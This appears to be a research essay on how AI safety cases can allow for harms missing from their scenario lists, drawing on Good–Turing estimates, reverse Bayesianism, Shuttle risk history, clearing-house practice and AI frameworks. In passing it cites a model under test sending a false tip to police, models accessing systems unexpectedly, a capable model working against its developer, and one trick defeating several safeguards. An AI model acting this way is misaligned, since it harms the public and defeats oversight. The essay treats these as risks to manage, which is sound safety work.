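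A record of use without serious harm can put an upper bound on the risk, including the risk from outcomes nobody listed, as long as the evaluators would recognise a failure when it happened. But bounding the risk at 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 years of use without serious harm. A developer could pool the records of many copies of a model, but copies share the same faults, so their records are not independent.

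Before April 2020, the main American oil contract had produced roughly 9,000 daily settlement prices, none of them negative. The rule of three puts the chance of a negative price below about 1 in 3,000 a day. That may well have been right as an average over 37 years, but the rule works for a particular day only if that day resembles the earlier ones. On Friday 17 April, the storage tanks at Cushing were 76% full and the contract was about to expire, so the chance of a negative price on Monday was much higher than the average.

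### Types seen only once

The Good–Turing estimate uses the events that have occurred as well as the number of trials. McAllester and Schapire describe its origin in the Second World War in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. Part of each key for the German navy's Enigma machine was a three-letter sequence that somebody picked from a book. People tended to open the book at the same places, such as where the binding had creased, so some sequences came up repeatedly. Turing wanted to know the probability that the codebreakers had already seen the current sequence. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the method in 1953.

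The estimated chance that the next observation is of a new type is

G = (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

This works because we can remove a random observation from the sample and treat it as the next to arrive. It is new to the rest of the sample only if no other observation has the same type. The chance of picking such an observation is G.

In an invented example, testers record 200 findings about an AI model and sort them into types. Twelve types appear only once, so G, the estimated chance that the next finding is of a new type, is 12/200, or 6%. About six of the next 100 findings should belong to types absent from the first 200.

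On average the estimate is very accurate, with a bias of at most 1/n for n observations. A single sample can be much further off. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance M of a new type satisfies

M ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n).

For 200 findings and 95% confidence, the added margin is 65 percentage points, so the testers can be sure only that M is below 71%. Mathematicians have since tightened the bound. The version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the Good–Turing estimate to language models' training data, lowers the limit to roughly 40%. Both limits are worst-case guarantees, and the true figure will usually be closer to 6%. But a safety case that needs a guarantee would require far more data, since reducing the margin to one percentage point under the original bound takes about 850,000 findings.

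For rare harms, a margin of one percentage point is still far too wide. A safety case may have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, so the ratio between the estimate and the truth matters more than the difference. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator keeps this ratio close to 1 for every possible source of observations, however large the sample. If every type of outcome the testers have seen has occurred at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new type is zero, although the true chance could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

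### What the counts leave out

Both methods assume that every observation comes independently from one fixed source. The Bank of England's simulated market scenarios fit this assumption perfectly, because a computer drew them all from the same distribution, but the Good–Turing estimate would measure only what else the simulation could produce. Tests of an AI model fit the assumption reasonably well until the developer updates the model, connects it to new tools or attracts a different group of users. When people began asking ChatGPT for much more personal advice, earlier counts of its faults no longer predicted well what it would do next.

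The testers also decide what counts as a type. If they file the false murder tip in Philadelphia under "dishonest statements", they have probably seen that type before, so it does not raise the estimate. If they file it under "false reports to the police", it is a new type seen once, which does raise the estimate. Broader categories produce lower estimates, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to prefer them.

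Neither method measures severity. The 12 types seen once might all be spelling mistakes, and the next new type might be an attack on a power grid. The loss from the 2018 default at Nasdaq Clearing was about 400 times the largest margin breach in its energy back-tests. An analyst could have used those tests to estimate the frequency of breaches quite well and still had no idea how large the loss would be.

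The estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop testing. If a tenth of the findings are still the only ones of their type, the list of faults is unfinished and the testers should continue. A low figure suggests only that more tests of the same model in the same setting would turn up few new types of fault. If the setting changes, the testers have to start counting again.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

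A Bayesian, who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, starts with a fixed set of possible states of the world. Evidence can rule out some states and shift probability among the rest, but it cannot add a new one. Economists have therefore tried to model being unaware of a possibility, as opposed to being unsure about it.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who hires a builder without realising that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. This person doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and doesn't know that they don't know.

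Let Ω be the set of states and let an event E be a subset of it. K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows that E has happened, and U(E) is the set in which they are unaware of E. The symbol ¬ means "all the other states". The paper proposes three conditions:

- *Plausibility*: someone unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that they don't know it. So U(E) lies inside both ¬K(E) and ¬K(¬K(E)).
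- *KU introspection*: nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular event. So K(U(E)) is empty.
- *AU introspection*: someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it. So U(E) lies inside U(U(E)).

Standard models also assume that the person always knows that one of the states in Ω is the true one, so K(Ω) = Ω. Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

The first step follows from AU introspection, and the second from plausibility applied to the event U(E). By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω, which the person always knows. There is therefore no state in which anyone is unaware of anything. If we replace K(Ω) = Ω with the assumption that people know whatever follows from what they know, the result is just as odd, because a person who is unaware of even one event then knows nothing.

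Intuitively, someone who is certain that the truth lies in Ω must already be aware of every state in it, including the one with the forbidden driveway. A risk manager's model has the same limitation, as the election example with the late entrant showed.

The three economists allow that a person may know they are unaware of something, so the theorem does not rule out a general reserve for surprises. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the proof fails to establish the general claim, and that standard models can represent two of three notions of awareness. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper built a more general model in *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), in which people can be unaware of things. These models can describe who has overlooked what, but they do not give the probability of the overlooked outcome.

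### Making room for a new outcome

Anyone who discovers a missing outcome has to give it a probability and revise all the others. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes scaling down the old probabilities while keeping the ratios between them unchanged. If the new outcome gets probability ε, every old probability p becomes (1 − ε)p. This is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian learning, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest.

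Suppose a developer believes a deployment has a 98% chance of being safe and a 2% chance of causing a listed harm. Then someone discovers another way it could cause harm and assigns that harm a probability of 5%. The old figures shrink to 93.1% and 1.9%, so a safe outcome is still 49 times as likely as the listed harm, but the total chance of harm rises from 2% to 6.9%.

| Probability given to the new harm | Safe | Listed harm | Total harm |
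|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.02% | 1.98% | 2.98% |
| 5% | 93.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 78.4% | 1.6% | 21.6% |

The total depends almost entirely on the figure in the first column, and the rule doesn't specify how to choose it. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify starting probabilities either, and that both theories infer a person's beliefs from their choices. This is a fair defence of the theory, but little help to a developer who doesn't yet know what to believe.

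The rule covers several kinds of discovery. In the model, a state specifies what consequence each available act would have, so two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence, as Columbus did when he reached an unexpected continent, raises the number to 3² = 9. Sometimes the act and the consequence are both familiar and only the link between them is new. For example, a hazard list at a French hospital in Panama could have included yellow fever but not the bowls of water in which doctors stood the legs of beds to keep ants out. The mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in that water.

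### Objections to keeping the ratios

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that keeping the old ratios is often unreasonable, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which had not occurred to you. If you had thought an affair three times as likely as an innocent friendship, reverse Bayesianism requires you to keep that ratio, but most people would now think an affair much less likely relative to friendship.

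Their cinema example splits a known possibility into finer ones. You expect a foreign-language film, either a thriller or a comedy, then realise the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose an easy film, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You therefore come to think a thriller is more likely relative to a comedy, although you have added no new genre.

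In a safety case, reverse Bayesianism can move the old probabilities in the wrong direction. Suppose evaluators give a model a 2% chance of helping with a serious software attack, then learn that it has broken a signature scheme that experts had examined for two years. They should raise the 2%, since the same skill may be useful for both, but the rule lowers it slightly so that some probability can be assigned to the new harm.

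Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can answer that the evaluators have both become aware of a new kind of attack and received ordinary evidence about the model's skill. On this view, the evaluators should first make room for the new attack while keeping the ratios between the old probabilities the same, then revise those ratios in light of the evidence. Steele and Stefánsson call this division artificial, because in their examples nothing further happens between the two steps. This is a good objection to reverse Bayesianism as a general law of rationality. But the two steps work quite well as an office procedure, provided that the evaluators carry out the second step and somebody reviews every old entry after adding a new one.

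Sometimes the old entries need redefining before anyone can compare their probabilities. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that people must work out how their set of possibilities has changed before they apply any rule for extending their beliefs to it. For example, when the exchange cancelled the nickel trades, a trader who had listed "the sale goes through" had to split that entry into sales that stand and sales that the exchange later cancels. Part of an outcome the trader had counted as safe became a loss. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original theory to discoveries that rule out some of the old states.

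### A reserve for "something else"

Reverse Bayesianism applies after somebody discovers a new outcome. To have any protection before then, a developer has to give some probability to "something else", as Kaplan and Garrick did with their "other" category.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that such a catch-all makes sense. They argue that "none of the above" means everything in a complete set of possibilities except those listed, and a person with limited awareness has no access to the complete set. They accept that people can hold beliefs about vague propositions, but deny that rationality obviously requires people to include a catch-all. The difficulty is less serious for a safety case, which can define the category by its result. A clearing house's staff can understand "we run out of money for a reason that is not on our list" without imagining every possible event, and they could tell afterwards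 whether it had happened.

Choosing the figure is harder, and experts who set it by judgement tend to make it too small. In one experiment, experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and divided them among seven groups of causes, including "all other problems". A second set of mechanics got a list with three of the groups removed, and should have put all the cases from those groups under "all other problems". *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) notes that people do not move all of the missing probability there, and tests whether this is because they fail to think of the missing causes, find the categories ambiguous or doubt the story they have been given. The people who wrote a list of failure scenarios could easily make the same error when setting a reserve for unlisted outcomes.

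Past surprises provide an outside check. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people seem to learn which situations are more likely to surprise them. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their own theory to people who expect to discover outcomes they cannot yet describe. Stefánsson thinks rationality hardly constrains how people respond to a surprise, but he argues that it strictly constrains how they can expect to respond to one they see coming.

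People who expect their next review to raise a risk estimate should raise it now. In an invented example, five of 20 reviews of similar systems found a new serious hazard, and each discovery added 4 in 10,000 to the estimated yearly risk. The next review should then add 1 in 10,000 on average, so the current estimate should already include that amount. That amount is only a minimum, because it leaves out hazards that no review would find.

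### How such reserves have performed

NASA has perhaps the best record to learn from. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* compares estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk with a later analysis that drew on both fatal accidents.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on a flight |
|---|---|
| 1982, engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
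| 1983, failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995, partial risk model | 1 in 131 |
| 1998, similar model | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010, full risk models | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Later analysis, for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The estimates from different years describe different versions of the Shuttle, so for a fairer comparison Benjamin and colleagues took the later risk model and removed what NASA had learned from the accidents. By this method, the actual risk before the 25th flight, in which Challenger was destroyed, was about five times what a detailed model could have shown at the time. By the 87th flight, the actual risk was about three times what such a model could have shown.

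These ratios mostly measure how far listed scenarios proved worse than assumed, so they can't isolate the risk of unlisted outcomes. A developer whose listed scenarios add up to 1 in 10,000 could multiply by five and report 5 in 10,000, but the added 4 in 10,000 would not represent unlisted outcomes alone. The Shuttle figures combine unknown risks with ones that engineers knew about and underestimated, and both accidents came from risks they had underestimated. NASA knew that the rubber seals on the booster rockets could fail in the cold and that foam could break off the fuel tank and damage the spacecraft. The multiplier also leaves out any danger that never caused an accident.

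A multiplier also makes the reserve shrink whenever the listed risks shrink. If the developer halves the risk of every listed scenario, the reserve falls from 4 to 2 in 10,000, although nobody has learned anything about unlisted ones. A fixed amount added to the total avoids this problem.

New rockets provide a larger sample. Across 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999, about 28% of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with about 7% over the long run. Engineers must have expected the causes of some early failures, so the fourfold difference doesn't measure surprise alone either. It still suggests that a new system needs a larger reserve than a familiar one. AI developers replace their models within months, so much of their experience comes from systems as new as a rocket on its first few launches.

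A familiar system may need to be treated as new after a procedure changes. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, to comply with a directive from the American workplace safety regulator, far more debris struck the spacecraft. This increased the total risk by about 80%, according to the retrospective analysis. A reserve based on earlier flights would have been too small after the change.

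Nobody can directly check whether a reserve for a rare disaster was the right size, because the true probability is not observable. A cost reserve can be checked against the final cost when the project ends. According to NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory research cited by Benjamin and colleagues, a study of 34 missions found that project managers underestimated costs regardless of project size, and that their cost reserves had become no more accurate in 20 years. Safety engineers get much less feedback, so there is little reason to expect their reserves to be more accurate.

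### Using a reserve when the list changes

A reserve is the only one of these methods that sets aside probability for outcomes nobody has imagined. Suppose a developer reserves 10 in 10,000 for unlisted harms and then discovers one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Moving that amount to the list would leave a reserve of 9 in 10,000. But the discovery is also a sign that the list was less complete than the developer thought. In the Good–Turing estimate, every new type seen once raises the estimated chance of another. Unless the developer had expected about that many discoveries, it should consider restoring the reserve to 10 in 10,000 or raising it further.

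A developer that cannot defend a figure for u, the yearly risk from unlisted outcomes, can still work out how large u would have to be to change the decision. Suppose its policy permits a yearly risk of 20 in 10,000 and the listed scenarios account for 1 in 10,000. It can release the model if u is no more than 19 in 10,000, and reviewers may be able to agree that u is above or below that limit without agreeing on its value. If the policy permits only 2 in 10,000, u can be no more than 1 in 10,000. Neither the test counts nor the record of rockets could support a claim that precise about a new AI model, so the developer would have to rely on limits to the damage the model could do.

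## Which clearing-house practices a safety case can adopt

Clearing houses have five practices that help when a list of scenarios is incomplete. They write down how severe a scenario must be, work backwards from failure to what could cause it, have outsiders check their models, decide in advance what will trigger a revision, and hold money to cover losses their scenarios missed. AI developers now do something similar to each of these under their own published safety frameworks and an EU code of practice.

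### The Code and the company frameworks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the list does not include Meta or Nvidia. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

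Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile a list of other large-scale risks, drawing on past incidents, near misses and information from regulators. For each risk, they write scenarios, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may release the model only if they judge each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

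The company frameworks require much less searching. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research group SaferAI first published in December 2025, scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers gave each framework a percentage score on each criterion, and colleagues checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

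| Commitment | Scores of the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|
| Search for unknown kinds of risk before release | All between 0% and 10% |
| Look for new kinds of risk after release | Nine at 10% or below; best 50% |
| Add newly found risks to the risk models | Ten at 10% or below; best 75% |
| State acceptable risk as a probability and a severity | None above 10% |
| Let outside evaluators report without interference | All 0% |

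The researchers graded written promises, so a company can score badly despite good unpublished practices, or score well while breaking its promises. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended testing in 2022 but gets no credit for work that its framework leaves out. The Anthropic scores are also for a version of the framework that the company has since replaced. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. These are reasons to distrust the ranking, but they matter less for the search for unknown risks, where all 12 companies scored close to zero.

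### A written standard of severity

Cover-2 turns the vague phrase "extreme but plausible" into a calculation. Two AI developers have put numbers on the size of a harm but have not set a maximum probability for it. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the Code, developers define measurable levels of capability for each named risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why their use of these levels keeps the risk acceptable.

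Cover-2 itself may be the more useful practice to adopt. Suppose a developer relies on training the model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that blocks them, and a monitor that closes suspicious accounts. Each misses one dangerous request in 100. If the misses are independent, one request in a million gets past all three. Under a rule like Cover-2, the developer would assume that the two most important safeguards fail together, perhaps because the same trick defeats both. The remaining safeguard would then let through one request in 100, 10,000 times as many.

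The developer would have to show that it could tolerate the failure of two safeguards, or add another. Nobody needs to know why the two failed, so the rule gives some protection against causes not on the list. It does not protect against a thief who copies the model and runs it without any of the safeguards.

A standard should also specify how strong an attacker the tests represent. The attack on HAWK, for example, cost far more than the cyber template allows an amateur to spend. If a developer states the attacker budget it assumed, readers can at least see which attackers the tests leave out.

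### Reverse stress tests

The Code requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours", but developers do this testing to better understand a risk they have already identified. Someone testing a model for biological-weapons risks may find a new kind of danger, but has no duty to look for one. The testing also differs from a reverse stress test, which starts from a disaster rather than from what the model does. The counter-cases that outside reviewers wrote about DeepMind's model are closer to what clearing houses do.

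An example in Collman, Rogero and Brewer's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* shows why the starting point matters. The disaster is an engineered pathogen, which a model might make possible through practical knowledge of biology, a general ability to learn new skills, or skill at planning and delegating. Any one of these could be enough, and the paper warns that there may be others. A developer that starts from "biology" on its list of capabilities may never test the model's skill at planning.

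Finding failure scenarios is easier for a clearing house than for an AI developer, because a clearing house has one definition of failure, running out of money, and a formula for the loss in each scenario. The Bank of England could therefore search 50,000 scenarios by computer. No formula converts a model's behaviour into deaths, so an AI developer has to rely mostly on people to find the scenarios. Those people also have to choose which disasters to start from, and that list can be incomplete too.

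A list of disasters is probably much shorter than a list of their causes, because many causes lead to the same few disasters. A team that began with "payments stop across a country" and kept asking how that could happen would have had a fair chance of thinking of forged digital signatures.

### Independent validation

EU rules require clearing houses to have their models validated independently. In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which later reports list under SpaceX) have promised to hire outside auditors. They signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 and agreed on dates on 3 December. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

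| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would address incidents like those Anthropic disclosed between July and October. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set date to finish their work.

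Whether these audits help with unlisted outcomes will depend on their scope. Anthropic's 2025 framework provided for outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers with that scope can confirm that staff tested every risk on the list without checking whether the list is right. Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate sections on how Anthropic selects reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain.

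The Code's access rules are stronger than any in the 12 frameworks. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already shown to be safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

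Access and independence may not be enough. Before the nickel squeeze, the London Metal Exchange dismissed an outside warning about its price bands. A safety case therefore needs a rule for what happens after a reviewer objects. A clearing house cannot adopt a significant model change until its regulator has validated it, but an auditor hired under a voluntary accord has no comparable power to stop a release.

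### Revision triggers

In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for advanced AI, borrowing methods from self-driving cars. The developer links each claim to measurable indicators, and software flags the claim for review when an indicator crosses its limit. They demonstrated the method on a cyber safety case. Their proposal was an early attempt to make continuous revision part of an AI safety case, which developers had mostly treated as a document to finish before release.

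The following year, the Code made revision a commitment, but without the automation. A signatory's model report must justify releasing the model and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model's abilities, tools or uses change materially, or after a serious incident or near miss involving that model or a similar one. With some exceptions, it must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

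The developer must finish the new assessment before releasing a deliberate change. Like the clearing houses' rule for new contracts, this requirement applies before anyone is harmed. After other events, the developer only has to act within "a reasonable amount of time". At a hypothetical doubling time of four months, a capability would grow by a factor of 2.8 between six-monthly reports.

The Code's list of named risks also needs revising. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted a foresight unit at the EU's AI Office, because "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier".

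The best example so far of an AI trigger that worked early is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" standard. The standard added protection against theft of the model and safeguards against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic acted without proof that the model was dangerous, because its policy required it to show that a model was still sufficiently far from the danger threshold, and it could no longer do so.

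CME's plan for negative oil prices reversed the burden of proof by keeping the old formula until a settlement price showed that a new one was needed. Under a rule like Anthropic's, CME would have switched before the crash, as soon as its staff could no longer show that the price would stay above zero.

Anthropic was able to act on a doubt because the required action caused fairly little disruption. Customers kept the model, and most had no reason to ask about weapons. A rule that withdrew the whole product at the same level of doubt would be far more disruptive, and managers would be under pressure to decide that no doubt existed. The policy also applied only to dangers that someone had already named, and Anthropic had listed this one years earlier.

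Companies can rewrite their triggers, too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. A substantially different version followed in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the staff member who led the rewrite welcomed the removal of some old requirements, describing them as "distorting our safety efforts". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions. Both may be right, because a bad trigger should be removed, but outsiders cannot rely on one that its owner can remove alone. Clearing houses have less freedom because their duty to revise is set by law.

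### One claim, rewritten

A developer might claim that a small, cheap model "cannot meaningfully help anyone attack critical infrastructure." This claim does not specify which version, which attackers or which kinds of help it covers, or when staff should stop believing it. Here is an invented replacement.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Domain | Version 4.1, used through our website, without internet access or the ability to run code, does not raise an amateur with $1,000 and one month to the level of a security apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in power and water companies' software. We make no claim about other versions, other attackers or cryptography. |
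| Evidence | Volunteers using the model scored less than half as well as apprentices. |
| Observations that void it | The model finds a serious, previously unknown weakness in such software. Volunteers reach half the apprentices' score. We learn that the tests were easier to fail than real use. This model or a similar one helps with an attack that the tests do not represent. |
| Trigger | Permission to release belongs to this version with these tools. It ends when either changes, when any of the observations above occurs, or after 90 days. |
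| Action | Within four hours, staff return users to the last version with valid permission, or switch the service off if there is none. |
| Who can order it | The safety officer on duty, alone. Restarting needs the head of safety and the board's risk committee. |

The trigger has to work even if the next version is suddenly much better at hacking. A rule such as "reassess when the score reaches 40% of the apprentices' score" fails if one version scores 30% and the next 120%. The rewritten claim works for a jump of any size, because the new version has no permission until it passes the test. The jump will first appear during that test, so evaluators have to run it offline.

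An old version can also become more dangerous when people discover better prompts or connect it to outside tools. Because the volunteers have to score below half the apprentices' level, the claim holds as long as the real help is less than twice what the tests measured. The 90-day limit means somebody has to check whether that is still likely.

Who responds when a threshold is crossed matters as much as the threshold itself. During the nickel squeeze, the staff on duty had no instruction to wake a manager. Under the Code, a signatory can partly meet its duty to define responsibilities by assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or products. The rewritten claim goes further by letting one such person stop the service without a meeting.

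False alarms are the main drawback. If the trigger fires wrongly four times a year and each review takes two days, users spend eight days, about 2% of the year, on an older version. That would be tolerable for most chatbots. It could be dangerous in a hospital that depends on the newer version, so the developer has to keep a tested replacement ready. Nvidia's framework includes regular safety drills, and a developer could use a drill to check whether four hours is realistic.

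News of the HAWK attack would void this claim if the model responsible were similar enough. Otherwise the claim would stand, but nobody could cite it as evidence about cryptography, which it explicitly excludes. The excluded attacks still add to the total risk, and the safety case has to address them elsewhere.

### Resources for losses beyond the list

The Code's closest equivalent to a reserve is a safety margin. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and for people getting around the safeguards. They must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. If earlier models were 30% more capable in users' hands than in tests, a developer should allow for a gap of at least 30% in the next assessment.

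This is sensible, but developers apply the margin to risks they have identified. In the election example, a bigger allowance for each of the three listed candidates would still have left no allowance for the fourth. Developers must judge the overall risk acceptable, and they could include an entry called "other" in that judgment, but the Code does not explicitly require one.

Money in a default fund can pay for a loss from any cause. Most AI safeguards are much more specialised. For example, a filter for questions about viruses does not stop a false tip to the police. The closest substitutes for a default fund are measures that limit the harm from any failure, such as releasing a model to a few vetted users first, denying it access to payment systems, or keeping the ability to withdraw it. A developer that lets people download the model cannot withdraw it after release.

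Developers could also pool money to compensate victims. This would suit harms like the CrowdStrike crash, where most of the damage was financial. It would give each company a reason to examine the others' lists of failure scenarios, because it might have to pay for what they missed, as Nasdaq's members paid for Aas's default. Fines under California's law on advanced AI don't compensate victims, and they are capped at $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the damage in xAI's definition of severe harm.

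### Where the comparison breaks down

A clearing house learns every day whether its margins were large enough, while AI developers have few serious incidents to learn from. A clearing house's losses are also in money, which can be replaced. Nasdaq's members could refill their default fund within a week, but nobody can reverse deaths or recall a dangerous model that thousands of strangers have copied.

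The size of the worst possible loss also matters. If that loss is M and unlisted outcomes cause serious harm with probability u, they add at most u × M to the expected loss. If u is 1 in 10,000 and M is $1 billion, that is $100,000, which a company could set aside. If the worst outcome is the death of a billion people, the same probability gives 100,000 expected deaths. A financial reserve can't make up for those deaths, so a developer can do more by reducing M than by refining its estimate of u.

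Even in finance the money does not protect everybody, as the nickel sellers found when the London Metal Exchange cancelled their trades.

### Unreasonable confidence

In an essay from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, Collman and colleagues say they think this difference in scale undermines the existing frameworks. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, which requires avoiding the mines you can detect, getting better at detecting mines, and avoiding those you still can't detect. In the five frameworks they read, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, they found some effort at the first task, less at the second and almost none at the third.

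Collman and colleagues' best evidence is a passage in Anthropic's policy of March 2025. The company explicitly undertook to make a compelling case for the completeness claim, that no threat it had left unevaluated carried a substantial amount of risk. The same policy left out highly persuasive AI models because Anthropic did not yet understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues object that a poor understanding of a risk is no reason to think it small. The only answer seems to be an argument that the risk from persuasion was low.

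They also argue that covering 99% of the ways into a system may stop only 1% of attacks. A burglar who tries 100 doors needs only one to be unlocked. By contrast, if 100 equally likely accidents could cause a disaster, preventing 99 of them removes 99% of the risk. An incomplete list is therefore much more dangerous when the threat comes from criminals, or from a capable model working against its developer, than when it comes from accidents.

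They want developers to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk they are willing to accept, and to stop development when the estimated risk is too high. They expect honest figures to show that it should stop now. Critics can dispute a published guess, but it can also reassure people who should be worried, as NASA's early figures for the Shuttle could have done. It may be safer to ask only how large the unlisted risk would have to be to change the decision.

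Listing failure scenarios is still worthwhile, since part of the test for a safety case is avoiding the dangers that can be detected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so for many of them an incomplete list is not yet the main problem. Anthropic had safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4 because biological weapons were on its list.

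Collman and colleagues describe an oil industry practice that AI developers could adopt with little effort. After an accident or a near miss, investigators check whether the company had already formally recorded the hazard. If not, they add it to the record, and managers must then either sign off on the risk or adopt a plan to reduce it. For the Philadelphia tip, the new entry might be "a model under test sends false information to a public authority", and it would name the manager who has to deal with the hazard.
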